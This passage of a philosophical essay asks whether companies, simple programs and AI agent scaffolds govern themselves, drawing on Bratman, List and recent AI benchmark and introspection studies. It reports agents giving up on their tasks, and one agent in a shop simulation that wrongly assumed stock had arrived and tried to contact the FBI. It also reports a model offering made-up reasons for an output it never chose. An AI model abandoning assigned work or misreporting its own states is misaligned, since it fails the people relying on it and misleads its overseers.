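You find that division by dividing each sum by the size of the smaller group and choosing the lowest result. In a system of two switches, A and B, Φ is zero if each reverses its own state, because randomising one makes no difference to the other. If each copies the other, randomising B makes A's next state uncertain by one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Randomising A has the same effect on B, so Φ is two bits.

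Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but does not seem to produce consciousness, and the cortex appears much more integrated. Researchers have also sent magnetic pulses into people's brains. In conscious people the cortex responded in a complex, widespread pattern, and as consciousness faded the response became local or stereotyped.

List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in a typical company. Applied to the ferry company, they look like this:

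- **Self-contained departments.** The repair yard and the ticket office each depend much more on their own staff than on each other, so dividing the company between them breaks few connections.
- **Robust decisions.** If three of the nine directors voted at random, the other six would adjust, and the board's procedures would keep it working in a fairly orderly way.
- **Thinking inside heads.** Individual members do most of the company's information processing, and the connections between them add only a moderate amount.

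He concludes that a typical group's Φ would be far lower than a rat's or mouse's. Under the theory's "exclusion postulate", when systems are nested, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Each member's brain would presumably have a higher Φ than the company, so the company would have no experience even if its own Φ were considerable.

### What rests on the theory

List's argument relies on only one part of integrated information theory, the claim that a high Φ is *necessary* for much consciousness. He can therefore accept Aaronson's example of a mathematical system that does difficult but mechanical number-crunching and has a very high Φ, though it is hard to believe that the system is conscious.

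But if Φ has nothing to do with consciousness, the argument fails. Global workspace theory, a rival account, associates consciousness with a central exchange that gathers information from specialised parts and redistributes it. A company's head office may be such an exchange. List replies that this theory explains awareness and merely stipulates that experience comes with it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, because it integrates information on an enormous scale. List thinks Schwitzgebel means integration in a looser sense than the one Φ measures.

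List also only estimates Φ, since calculating it would require a complete wiring diagram of the company. *What it might be like to be a group agent* calls his rejection of group consciousness too quick and argues that groups could, in principle, integrate enough information. List allows that a science-fiction group might. The disagreement over Φ is therefore partly about how far to generalise from existing organisations such as the ferry company.

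Even if List is right, he supports only the third premise, since he still counts companies as agents. Someone who relies on him to show that there is no conscious subject needs a separate argument that autonomy requires one.

### Borrowing a member's experience

Stephanie Collins's *I, Volkswagen* (2022) offers the ferry company a different way to meet the condition. Collins notes that people who think groups can be blameworthy tend to compare them to complicated robots, though we don't blame robots. She thinks blame requires "moral self-awareness", which robots lack. A group can have it because its flesh-and-blood members are parts of it, and under certain conditions the *group's* self-awareness can occur in one of them. When a captain thinks with horror of the night the company sailed with a faulty fire door, perhaps the company is aware through her of what it did.

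Leffler objects that if companies had emotions through their members, those emotions should matter as much as other human emotions. We would then have to worry about punishing companies too harshly, and we don't. Collins could reply that we already care about the captain's distress and needn't count it twice. A more serious difficulty is that the captain is a subject who can herself be horrified, unlike the part of Ruth's brain where Ruth's horror may occur. It is therefore at least as natural to say that the captain is horrified by what the company did as to say that the company is.

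If Collins is right, requiring consciousness would not exclude the ferry company or other groups with suitable members. It could still exclude the van program and the scaffold, which have no members to feel anything on their behalf.

### Experience as a test

Suppose someone builds a functional duplicate of Ruth that has no experience. It opens a bakery, adopts a policy against revenge and gives the flour merchant an honest answer. On another day it posts a lie that violates its policy. The planning theory distinguishes these two days just as it does for Ruth. If self-governance requires consciousness, the duplicate governs itself on neither day, and we need another word for the difference. Some people will accept that, while others will take it as evidence that the difference between such days in Ruth's life doesn't depend on experience either.

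Some materialists deny that such a duplicate is possible, because they think anything that functions as Ruth does must be conscious. For them, requiring consciousness amounts to requiring some functional organisation that nobody can yet specify. By contrast, integrated information theory holds that consciousness requires physical integration and that functional integration isn't enough, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*. A computer could then reproduce everything Ruth's mind does and still have little or no experience, depending on how its hardware is wired.

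Making a system conscious doesn't make it autonomous either. The addict is conscious, and so is Ruth when she posts her second lie. As Nahmias and his colleagues point out, people probably ascribe less free will to a conscious agent whose reasoning is severely impaired. Consciousness can therefore only supplement the other conditions. Requiring it may not even exclude many systems, because on integrated information theory many simple systems have a Φ above zero and so are slightly conscious. If the van program's computer turned out to be one of them, its table of points would be no more of a standpoint than before, so the program must fail to be autonomous for some other reason.

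Someone who thinks autonomy requires consciousness cannot yet say whether the scaffold governs itself, because experts in 2026 have not settled whether AI systems are conscious. They disagree about which theory of consciousness is right. A global workspace theorist would ask how the scaffold shares information among its parts, while an integrated information theorist would examine the physical machine. Véliz suspects that a mind may need a biological body and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms are sentient. Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism's Revenge*, reports that users increasingly attribute minds to AI systems, some playfully and some sincerely, but these attributions may only reflect how well the systems talk.

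## Whether coherence excludes the doubtful cases

If the van program would have no standpoint even on a slightly conscious computer, a defender who wants to exclude it must find another fault in it. Bratman's model already requires an agent's standpoint to be coherent enough to amount to a clear position, and this requirement might exclude the program without mentioning experience. If the doubtful cases lack the coherence that people have, the defender can reject premise 3 without adding anything to the theory.

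### What the norms require

Brunero, in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, quotes the form in which Bratman stated two of the norms in 2009. Slightly simplified, they are:

- **Consistency.** It is irrational to intend A and intend B while believing that A and B are not possible together.
- **Means-end coherence.** It is irrational to intend E, to believe that M is a necessary means to E and that M requires one to intend it now, and yet not to intend M now.

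Bratman calls each of these irrational only *pro tanto*, or as far as it goes, because he allows for rare exceptions.

Plans must also be jointly realisable, and checking them in pairs doesn't establish this. Suppose Ruth has £6,000 and intends to spend £3,000 on an oven, £3,000 on a van and £3,000 on a shopfront. No two of these plans conflict, but she can't afford all three. To meet the full requirement, it must be possible for all her plans to succeed while everything she believes is true.

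The norms concern how attitudes fit together, not whether they are correct. If Ruth wrongly believes that the bank takes loan applications only in March, and plans accordingly, her attitudes are still coherent.

Suppose Ruth intends to open the bakery in October and also intends to work in Lisbon until Christmas, and knows that she can't do both. Her first intention seems to make opening the bakery part of her standpoint, and her second seems to exclude it. Bratman concludes that in such a case there is no clear answer to the question of where she stands on the bakery. He says the same of someone who intends an end but not the means she knows she must intend now. Since self-governance is guidance by the agent's standpoint, Ruth doesn't govern herself with regard to the bakery until she gives up one of the two plans.

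Bratman uses this to argue that our reason to govern ourselves is also a reason to keep our plans coherent. Sergio Tenenbaum objected in 2019 that the argument fails for coherence over time. Shemmer, in *Synchronic Plan Rationality*, argues that it also fails for coherence at a single moment, because it doesn't give us a reason to be coherent on every occasion. The defender can stay out of this dispute about why anyone should try to be coherent, because she only needs to know whether something incoherent can have a standpoint.

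### A program that never contradicts itself

The van program satisfies the norms more reliably than Ruth does. Before it adopts a plan, it discards conflicting drafts and adds any missing steps, so it never intends two incompatible things, or intends a delivery without intending the means. Its plans are always consistent with its map, even if the map is out of date.

A simple system has few plans to keep coherent. Five plans form 10 pairs that might conflict, while fifty plans form 1,225. A device with a single goal can't have conflicting goals. So if we treat coherence as an achievement that counts towards autonomy, the simplest systems will achieve it most easily.

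Bratman's condition is that the standpoint *be* coherent, however it became so. If Ruth were so orderly by temperament that she never formed conflicting plans, she would not govern herself any less. So it doesn't help a defender to say that following a norm requires being able to break it, and that the van program can't.

We also expect coherent plans from people who are carrying out other people's decisions. In a review of Bratman's 2018 book, the philosopher Elijah Millgram gives the example of a battalion commander acting on orders. His superiors expect his plans to be consistent and to include all the necessary steps. If he leaves out the fuel, he fails in the same way as someone who forgets the fuel for her own expedition. Millgram uses the case to question whether self-governance explains what is wrong with incoherence. The case also suggests that coherent plans are poor evidence of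 who is in charge.

### Three directors and a fire door

A company has more difficulty being coherent, because its members can each be consistent while their combined votes are not. Suppose the ferry company leaves safety decisions to three of its directors. Its policy is to take a ship out of service for the week exactly when a fault is dangerous *and* the crew can't repair it overnight. An engineer reports a faulty fire door, and the directors vote:

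| | Is the fault dangerous? | Is an overnight repair impossible? | Should the ship come out of service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each director applies the policy correctly to their own opinions. But if the company adopts the majority view in every column, it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. It then has a policy of withdrawing such ships, believes that this is such a ship, and intends to let it sail.

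A premise-based procedure prevents this. The directors vote only on the first two questions, and the company derives the answer to the third from the results. The company then withdraws the ship, although two of the three directors think it should sail. The directors could instead vote only on the third question, which would also avoid a contradiction. But the company would then have no view on whether the fault is dangerous, which an inspector may well want to know.

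List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Suppose a procedure counts all members equally, treats all questions alike, and settles each question only by the members' views on that question. If the questions include two premises and their conjunction, the procedure cannot guarantee complete and consistent answers for every combination of consistent opinions. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit conclude that a group's view on a question is not a simple function of its members' views on that question. To see this, suppose the first director still answers yes to everything and the other two now answer no to everything. One director still favours withdrawing the ship and two still oppose it, but under the premise-based procedure the company now lets the ship sail.

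The example shows that a coherent company can hold a position that most of its directors reject, which makes it harder to say that the standpoint is simply theirs. But the company's view still depends on its members' views taken together, so the example doesn't reveal a mind separate from theirs. List adds in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that disagreement among members does not count against treating a group as an agent, as long as we still need to treat it as one to explain its behaviour. He also suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does.

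Coherence therefore excludes the ferry company only if it votes on every question separately and lets the contradictions stand. If it uses a premise-based procedure, it passes, but somewhat as the van program does, because a rule makes the results fit together. The rule doesn't ensure that the directors vote sincerely. If the second director cares only about keeping the ship at sea, he can deny that the fault is dangerous. The first column then has two votes against, so the ship sails.

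### Agents that run a shop

The agent scaffold has no comparable guarantee, because its plans are text that a language model writes and rereads. Experiments are needed to determine whether these plans cohere over weeks of work.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents of this kind a simulated vending machine to run. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings over up to 2,000 messages. It could store notes outside its context window, the limited stretch of text that the model saw at any one time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476, and every model had runs in which it broke down. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent assumed that its orders had arrived before they had, failed to stock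 the machine and declared the business closed. When it was still charged the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI. The paper found no clear link between such breakdowns and the point at which the context window filled up.

In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) set agents the harder task of running an online shop for a simulated year, with a catalogue of 98,843 real products. They ran each of eight models three times in each of two kinds of scaffold, one of them Hermes. The best combination of model and scaffold finished with 27.3 per cent of the average final assets of three people who had never run an online shop.

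They also ran a simple script, similar to the van program, that checked the shop every day, removed inactive products and those with supplier trouble, and filled the gaps from a market report. To measure steadiness, they found each operator's least active 30-day period and recorded the share of scheduled turns in which the operator did anything. The people and the script both scored 100 per cent, while the sixteen language-model combinations ranged from 10.6 to 99.4 per cent. The script also finished with more money than six of those combinations.

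It is less clear how much of this was incoherence in Bratman's sense. One agent, using the model Kimi K2.6, concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 turns. Another misremembered when the year ended and stopped filling empty places in its shop with 83 days to go. If these agents have beliefs, both acted consistently on false ones. A better example of incoherence is an agent that still aims to make money but leaves a product on sale after a string of refunds. Even that agent breaks the norm on means only if it believes that removing the product is necessary for making money.

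An agent's notes can matter as much as its model. *YC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on running a startup for a simulated year, but keeps only the last twenty turns in the model's context. Agents that don't write down which clients try to exploit them repeat costly mistakes.

The models have also changed quickly. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had six agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a coffee trade for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind. This comparison between models doesn't show how close they are to people. Still, a defender who excluded the scaffold because of the 2025 runs would have to revise her verdict with each new model.

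### Preferences that fit a scale, and some that don't

A standpoint includes views about what matters more, so a model's preferences should fit together as well as its plans. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested this by offering 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asking which they preferred. It then looked for a single scale that would predict the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the predicted probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

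P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which gives one half when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as *x* pulls ahead. The better the scale predicts choices that played no part in fitting it, the more coherent the preferences are. The fit improved with the size of the model. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*.

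The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also changed little when the questions appeared in seven languages, contained typing errors, used different wording or option labels, or came in the middle of long software logs.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that fitting a scale to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that coherent values should extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most attractive. If a model prefers outcome A to an alternative B, it should still prefer A when A is improved. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle, in which it prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A.

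The researchers kept 100 of these ladders and compared every rung with 30 other statements, twenty times each. A model passed on a ladder and statement only if it never chose a higher rung over the statement less often than a lower one. The sixteen model set-ups passed 59.5 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. The models for which direct comparisons were available picked the better of two rungs 97.3 per cent of the time, so misreading the ladders doesn't explain the failures.

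The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole ladder. Most choices did follow the general trend, but failures were most common on religion and personal freedom and least common on outcomes concerning life and species. Larger models did not do consistently better. Letting a model reason before it answered raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, but lowered GLM-4.5's score.

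Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem when they asked six models how much a person with stated tastes would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. No single scale of values could reproduce the answers. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, the result is more relevant to how the scaffold deals with its user than to any standpoint of its own.

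Even a coherent ranking may not influence what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings for seven models that predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

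In *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asks whether the models were already writing as well as they could. They probably weren't, because when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. The models also responded to at least some of the stated outcomes, since their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. A professional might do equally good work for any client, whatever she thinks of the cause, but she would normally have other occasions to act on her preferences. A ranking that guides nothing beyond answers to a questionnaire isn't a standpoint in Bratman's sense.

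### People of two minds

A defender who uses such results against the scaffold has to be careful, because people are not very coherent either. In Brunero's example, Sally is deciding whether to become a philosopher. She would find the work fulfilling, but a job in Silicon Valley would let her give far more to charity, which she also cares about. She doesn't prefer one career to the other, but she doesn't like them equally either.

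Frankfurt called ambivalence of this kind a disease of the will, and thought it as irrational as holding contradictory beliefs because it defeats a person's pursuit of her goals. Brunero replies that Sally can choose philosophy, succeed at it and still have mixed feelings. She might be more effective if she were wholehearted, but rationality requires only the means she believes necessary to her end, not the most effective ones.

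Sally doesn't violate Bratman's norms on plans, since she doesn't intend to pursue both careers. But Bratman also claims that self-governance requires a clear standpoint, which Sally seems to lack. Brunero objects that Bratman's argument would then give her a weighty reason to stop being ambivalent, though there is nothing wrong with her. Bratman can reply that Sally governs herself whichever career she chooses, just as Sartre's young man does each time he decides. But then a standpoint needs only modest coherence.

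Brunero also describes a professor whose plans are incoherent although his position is obvious. The professor intends to propose changes to the graduate programme and knows he must send his colleagues a draft before they meet. He gets distracted, never forms the intention to prepare one, and is furious with himself. His values and policies all favour the changes. Taken alone, the intention he has and the one he lacks make his position seem unclear, but the rest of his psychology leaves no doubt that he supports the changes. Brunero suggests that self-governance may also require carrying out one's stance, and that the professor may fail in this respect.

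Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, doubts that many people have consistent policies. On Bratman's account, a policy speaks for an agent only if it doesn't conflict with her other self-governing policies. But children pick up policies from parents, friends and television, and there is no reason to expect these to be consistent. A child can't sort them out by consulting the policies that speak for her, because she doesn't have any yet. Millgram also recalls the Romantics, who feared that a person without inner conflict could not mature.

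His main objection is that human lives come in segments. Someone may be a philosopher, then a journalist, then a media consultant, and each occupation has its own standards for what counts as a reason. People often move between them because of changes that no policy could have covered in advance. Millgram imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s, whose policies are to follow his old supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumours and keep politics out of career decisions. These policies are consistent, but following them could get him killed. If he abandons them and leaves, he may have no new policies for a while, but it would be strange to say that he has stopped directing his life.

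### Level, breadth and robustness

Suppose we scored coherence out of 100, and Sally, the furious professor and the fleeing one each scored about 60. The van program would score close to 100, so it would pass any minimum that the three people pass. A maximum score could exclude the program, but Ruth would then lose her autonomy when she resolved her last conflict, because her score would exceed the maximum.

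A minimum level of coherence would still exclude some companies and scaffolds some of the time. The vending agent probably fell below any reasonable minimum when it wrote to the FBI, and so would a ferry company that withdrew a ship on paper and sent it to sea. But Ruth also falls below it when she plans to spend the autumn in two countries. People, companies and scaffolds would each meet the minimum at some times and not at others, so it wouldn't separate people from the rest.

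Requiring breadth does better at excluding the van program. Ruth's attitudes have to fit together across much of her life, while the program's weights cover only deliveries. This requirement resembles Davidson's holism but is weaker, and it has to concern attitudes that bear on one another. Otherwise a programmer could meet it by adding tables for the canteen and the car park, which would be consistent with the rest only because no decision involved more than one table. If the programmer made all the tables draw on one budget, they would constrain one another, but the result would be a larger scheduling program, and it would be no easier to believe that it governed itself.

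The defender also can't demand much breadth. The man who has spent twenty years looking after his brother may have few other concerns, but he still directs his own life. The ferry company has more breadth, since its safety rule affects purchases, timetables and hiring. Breadth matters most for the scaffold. Its model can generate statements of preference about almost anything, but the findings of Ajayi and colleagues and Zhou and Ackerman suggest that such preferences don't fit together reliably and may have little effect on a model's work. This is a reason to doubt that the scaffold has its own standpoint, though a better model could remove that doubt.

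If we rank the cases by how well they stay coherent when disturbed, we get the wrong order. The van program checks every draft, so its plans stay consistent however many parcels arrive, even when a false map makes them wrong. A premise-based procedure gives the ferry company a consistent answer whatever combination of votes the directors cast. People do worse than either, since a change of wording alone can alter their choices, and a tired or frightened person can lose track of her plans altogether.

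Perhaps we should ask instead whether an agent notices its incoherence and repairs it, as the professor might do by writing his draft the night before the meeting. Doyle's program does something similar when its state breaks one of its own laws. But the professor is also angry with himself, because he cares whether he is someone who follows through on his plans. When the van program discards a draft plan that puts one van in two places, it checks only where the vans will be.

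## Whether self-reference excludes the doubtful cases

The professor's anger is about himself, and a defender might say that the van program differs because none of its states is about the program. She could then make self-reference a requirement for self-governance. The planning theory already contains three forms of self-reference. An agent's intentions at different times refer to each other, a policy can support its own role in deliberation, and the end of governing oneself over time refers to itself.

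### Plans that refer to plans

Ruth's January intention to apply for a loan and her March intention to carry it out refer to each other. The January intention can't directly move her pen two months later, with what Bratman calls a "ghostly hand", so it has to work through the March intention. Bratman notes that when people act together, their intentions even refer to themselves. Each partner intends that they open the bakery by way of both partners' intentions, including her own.

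All three doubtful cases have links like these. The van program's outline contains a blank for the eight o'clock routes, and the eight o'clock routine looks up the outline. The ferry company's five-year plan requires a review of the berths in year three, and the minutes of that review cite the plan. The scaffold's notes for the second week of June start from its notes for the first. Anything that carries out a plan in stages needs some cross-references, so requiring such references does not exclude any planner.

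Self-supporting policies serve a different purpose, which is to prevent a regress. Suppose Ruth asks why her policy about revenge should prevail over her desire for it. If she appeals to a second policy of following the first, she will need a third to support the second. Bratman avoids this by letting a policy refer to its own role. Ruth's policy is to give revenge no weight, and to do so because of this very policy, so she needs no further policy to support it.

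### A rule that keeps itself in force

A programmer can write a self-supporting rule in two lines. Suppose a very small delivery program has a slot that names the rule for its next decision, and she starts it off with rule R:

1. Count each late parcel as 5 points and each broken parcel as 8, and take the route with the lower total.
2. Then write "R" in the slot.

If the slot is empty, the program counts every late or broken parcel as one point. Each day it has to choose between a coast road that will make three parcels late and a mountain road that will break two.

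| | Coast road | Mountain road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| R is in the slot | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 × 8 = 16 | Coast |
| The slot is empty | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Mountain |

With both lines, the program takes the coast road every day. If the programmer deletes the second line, it takes the coast road on the first day and the mountain road from then on. The self-reference therefore changes what the program does.

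Like Ruth's policy, R sets weights, refers to itself and helps keep itself in force. But it doesn't restrain any contrary desire, and it isn't connected to anything else the program might care about. It also refers only to itself, not to the program. The sentence "This sentence has five words" refers to itself too, but nobody uses it to refer to herself. If the programmer copied R onto another computer, it would work the same way there with its content unchanged. Ruth's policy is about what *she* will treat as a reason, and she wouldn't acquire it just by learning that her sister had one like it.

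### The end of governing oneself

The end of governing oneself over time does concern the agent. Bratman introduces it to solve a puzzle about willpower. Suppose Ruth starts baking at four in the morning, so she resolves at breakfast to drink only one glass of wine at a party that night. She knows that at the party she will think more wine is worth it, and that she would regret it the next day. If she keeps her resolution, she acts against her evaluation at the party, so she seems not to govern herself at that moment. If she drinks more, she abandons her plan and so fails to govern herself over time. Yet resisting temptation seems to be a central case of self-governance.

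Bratman answers that Ruth's standpoint at the party includes the end of governing herself over time, as well as her resolution and her evaluation of the wine. That end can shift her standpoint back in favour of one glass. Her evaluation can then shift too, because she evaluates options by what matters to her.

Bratman's version of the end is conditional. It applies only if Ruth is carrying out a plan and her standpoint, *with this very end included*, would support a choice that fits with her earlier and later intentions. The end is reflexive because the condition refers to the end itself. Bratman remarks that an end of governing herself as much as possible would, by contrast, count against taking a nap.

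A calculation with invented numbers shows that this isn't circular. Suppose that for Ruth at the party, the pleasure of drinking more counts 6 and the easier morning she would have after one glass counts 4. To find out whether the end of governing herself over time applies, we provisionally add its weight to the score for one glass. If it counts 3, one glass scores 7 and wins, so the end applies. If it counts only 1, one glass scores 5 and loses, so the end doesn't apply. Ruth may then drink more and still govern herself at that moment, but not over time.

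A program could do this sum. It could even skip the condition and always add the bonus to its earlier plan, since it would make the same choice either way. But Bratman doesn't want an end of sticking to plans, which he regards as a concern with mental tidiness. He uses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle to show what else the end must take into account. Someone will pay you today if you decide today to drink a disgusting toxin tomorrow, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Once you have the money, a large enough bonus for sticking to plans would make you drink. Bratman's end wouldn't, because acting "together" with yourself at other times includes taking into account how you will later see the act, and you would regret drinking. Ruth, by contrast, will be glad in the morning that she stopped at one glass.

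A programmer could add this too, with a routine that predicts how tomorrow's scoring will rate today's choice and cancels the bonus if the rating is bad. The defender will say that the program still doesn't care about governing itself, but Bratman allows that self-governance may be an implicit end. He infers this end as the best explanation of how people can resist temptation without losing their self-governance, rather than by asking them what they care about. Ruth may never think about self-governance, and may have it as an end only in the sense that it helps explain why she puts down her glass.

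If the defender requires an explicit end, she excludes the man who looks after his brother, who has probably never thought about governing his life. If she accepts an implicit one, she has to explain why the bonus and the prediction don't amount to one. She could reply that Bratman requires a concern with self-governance for its own sake. That would also exclude a ferry company whose board turns down a takeover only because independence pays better. But a board might refuse because it wants the company to keep choosing its own routes, even if independence pays less. That company's end of self-governance would be better documented than most people's. In any case, Bratman requires the end only for self-governance over time, so a system without it might still govern itself at single moments.

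### The shopper with the torn sack

In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack so that he could tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, but Perry never caught up. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch.

During the chase Perry believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. That belief was true and was about Perry, but he didn't think of the shopper as himself, so he kept walking. Once he thought "I am making a mess", he had a reason to stop and deal with the sack in his own trolley.

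The new thought leads to different behaviour, so we can try to define it by what it does. We might say that a system thinks of itself as itself if it has a representation with two features. First, the representation's information comes by routes that normally concern that system alone, as Ruth learns about her own stomach through hunger. Second, the representation guides the system's behaviour directly, without a further belief about which thing the information concerns.

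Simple machines meet this definition. When the van program's disk is nearly full, a warning flag makes the program delete old logs. The flag responds only to that computer's disk and leads to action on that disk. Self-governance should therefore also require the system to represent its own policies and whether it follows them.

The ferry company could have its own version of the sugar trail case. Suppose it finds oil in the harbour and writes to the harbour master, demanding that he find the operator responsible. A month later, its repair yard traces the oil to one of the company's own ships. The company stops sending letters, sends the ship for repair, and begins its next memo with "We have a leak." Its records were about the company from the start, but they lead to orders to its own staff only after this discovery. If similar memos report where the company has broken its safety rule, its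 "we" meets the fuller definition. The functional definition doesn't require the company to be a further subject who thinks "we", so the company can meet it even if a critic is right that the first-person thought belongs to the clerk, who types "we" to mean the firm she works for.

The scaffold might find that someone is duplicating entries in the ledger every night, search the server's logs for the faulty program, discover that its own nightly task is to blame, and change its schedule. But it learned this from logs that its owner could also have read, whereas Ruth doesn't need to read her diary to know what she intends. Its use of the word "I" is also poor evidence, because a language model learns from text by people who use the word constantly. We need to know whether its statements about itself depend on the states they describe.

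### Whether models can report their own weights

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models further on examples of risky choices. The examples never stated that the model liked risk, but the models afterwards described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that the models may have had access to their new tendency, or the training may have produced the tendency and the self-description independently.

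Plunkett and colleagues then tested something much closer to a self-governing policy. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between products of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, using five random weights for features such as ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 of the characters' choices without showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights each model was using from new choices, and in separate sessions asked the model to state them.

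The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the training on choices, the correlations for the same models were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result. When the researchers then trained the models to report the weights of half the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75. The highest correlation found for people is about 0.80. But the models were choosing on behalf of Macbeth and other characters, and a model that can state the weights it uses when it plays Macbeth may have no policy of its own.

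In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a common cause of the choices and the reports. They repeated the experiment on open models from the Qwen3 family and saved copies of the largest one during training. An early copy's choices matched the target weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. A later copy reached 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for reports, although nobody had trained it to report. Smaller models learned to choose nearly as well but never learned to describe how they chose.

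The researchers next built 32 pairs of models on these two copies. The models in each pair made similar choices, but only one described its weights accurately. The researchers measured how much each part of the newly trained components mattered for choosing and for reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. This is evidence that an accurate model's reports draw on some of the same stored information as its choices. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't prove that a particular model's report is made up.

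### Whether models notice their own states

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study that first appeared in October 2025, tested whether a model could detect direct changes to its internal states. Lindsey recorded the activity inside a Claude model as it prepared to talk about a certain word, and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word about 20 per cent of the time, before it had written anything from which it could have worked out the answer. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, and the injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions.

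Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to self-governance. He inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also added the pattern for "bread" to its internal activity before the word appeared, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes gave a made-up reason for it. Adding the pattern afterwards didn't have this effect. So the model's claim about its intention depended partly on an earlier internal state, even though it hadn't chosen the word.

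Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 words to repeat the test of injected thoughts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B detected an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers, depending on where in the network the word was injected, but named the right word in at most 13.9 per cent. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". It also sometimes answered yes when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, though less often than when asked about injections into itself. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it.

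*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, another study from 2026, traced the detection to two groups of internal features. One group responds to the injected disturbance and suppresses the other, which otherwise produces the answer "no". The study also found that this circuit was absent before the models' later training, when a base model claimed to detect a disturbance about as often when none had been injected as when one had. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), models showed signs of detection in the probabilities of their possible answers, even while answering that they had detected nothing.

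Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that noticing something unusual is not the same as monitoring one's own states. They added trials in which they changed nothing inside the model but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain subject. Models that had seemed to pass the original test often reported an injected internal change in these trials too, and they couldn't reliably tell prompts from injections when offered both as answers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting a change inside oneself can count as introspective access, provided the report depends on the change internally and doesn't simply translate it into words.

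Other results are negative. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the computations of eight smaller open models and asked them whether anything had changed. None did better than chance, although a simple classifier could detect the changes from the models' internal activity. One model reported the changes almost perfectly after it was trained to do so. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an artificial "pain state" changed a model's behaviour, but the model hardly ever reported it more often than in matched controls. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that when a model states its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is, its answer follows the style of the text it has just written, which anyone could read.

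These experiments support the functional claim that some models can sometimes make statements about themselves that depend on the states they describe. They don't test whether models feel anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise describes such access as possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. For self-governance, the reports of weights matter more than the reports of injected words, because an agent that noticed every stray thought but didn't know what it treated as a reason would struggle to govern itself.

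### Thin and capable scaffolds

A defender could now require a causally grounded self-model, meaning a representation of the agent's own policies that changes because those policies change. Suppose the user asks the scaffold how it weighs accuracy against speed, and it answers that accuracy counts twice as much. If the user edits the file, the answer changes, but this shows only that the answer depends on the file. The scaffold's choices also depend on tendencies its language model acquired in training, and these may outweigh the file's contents.

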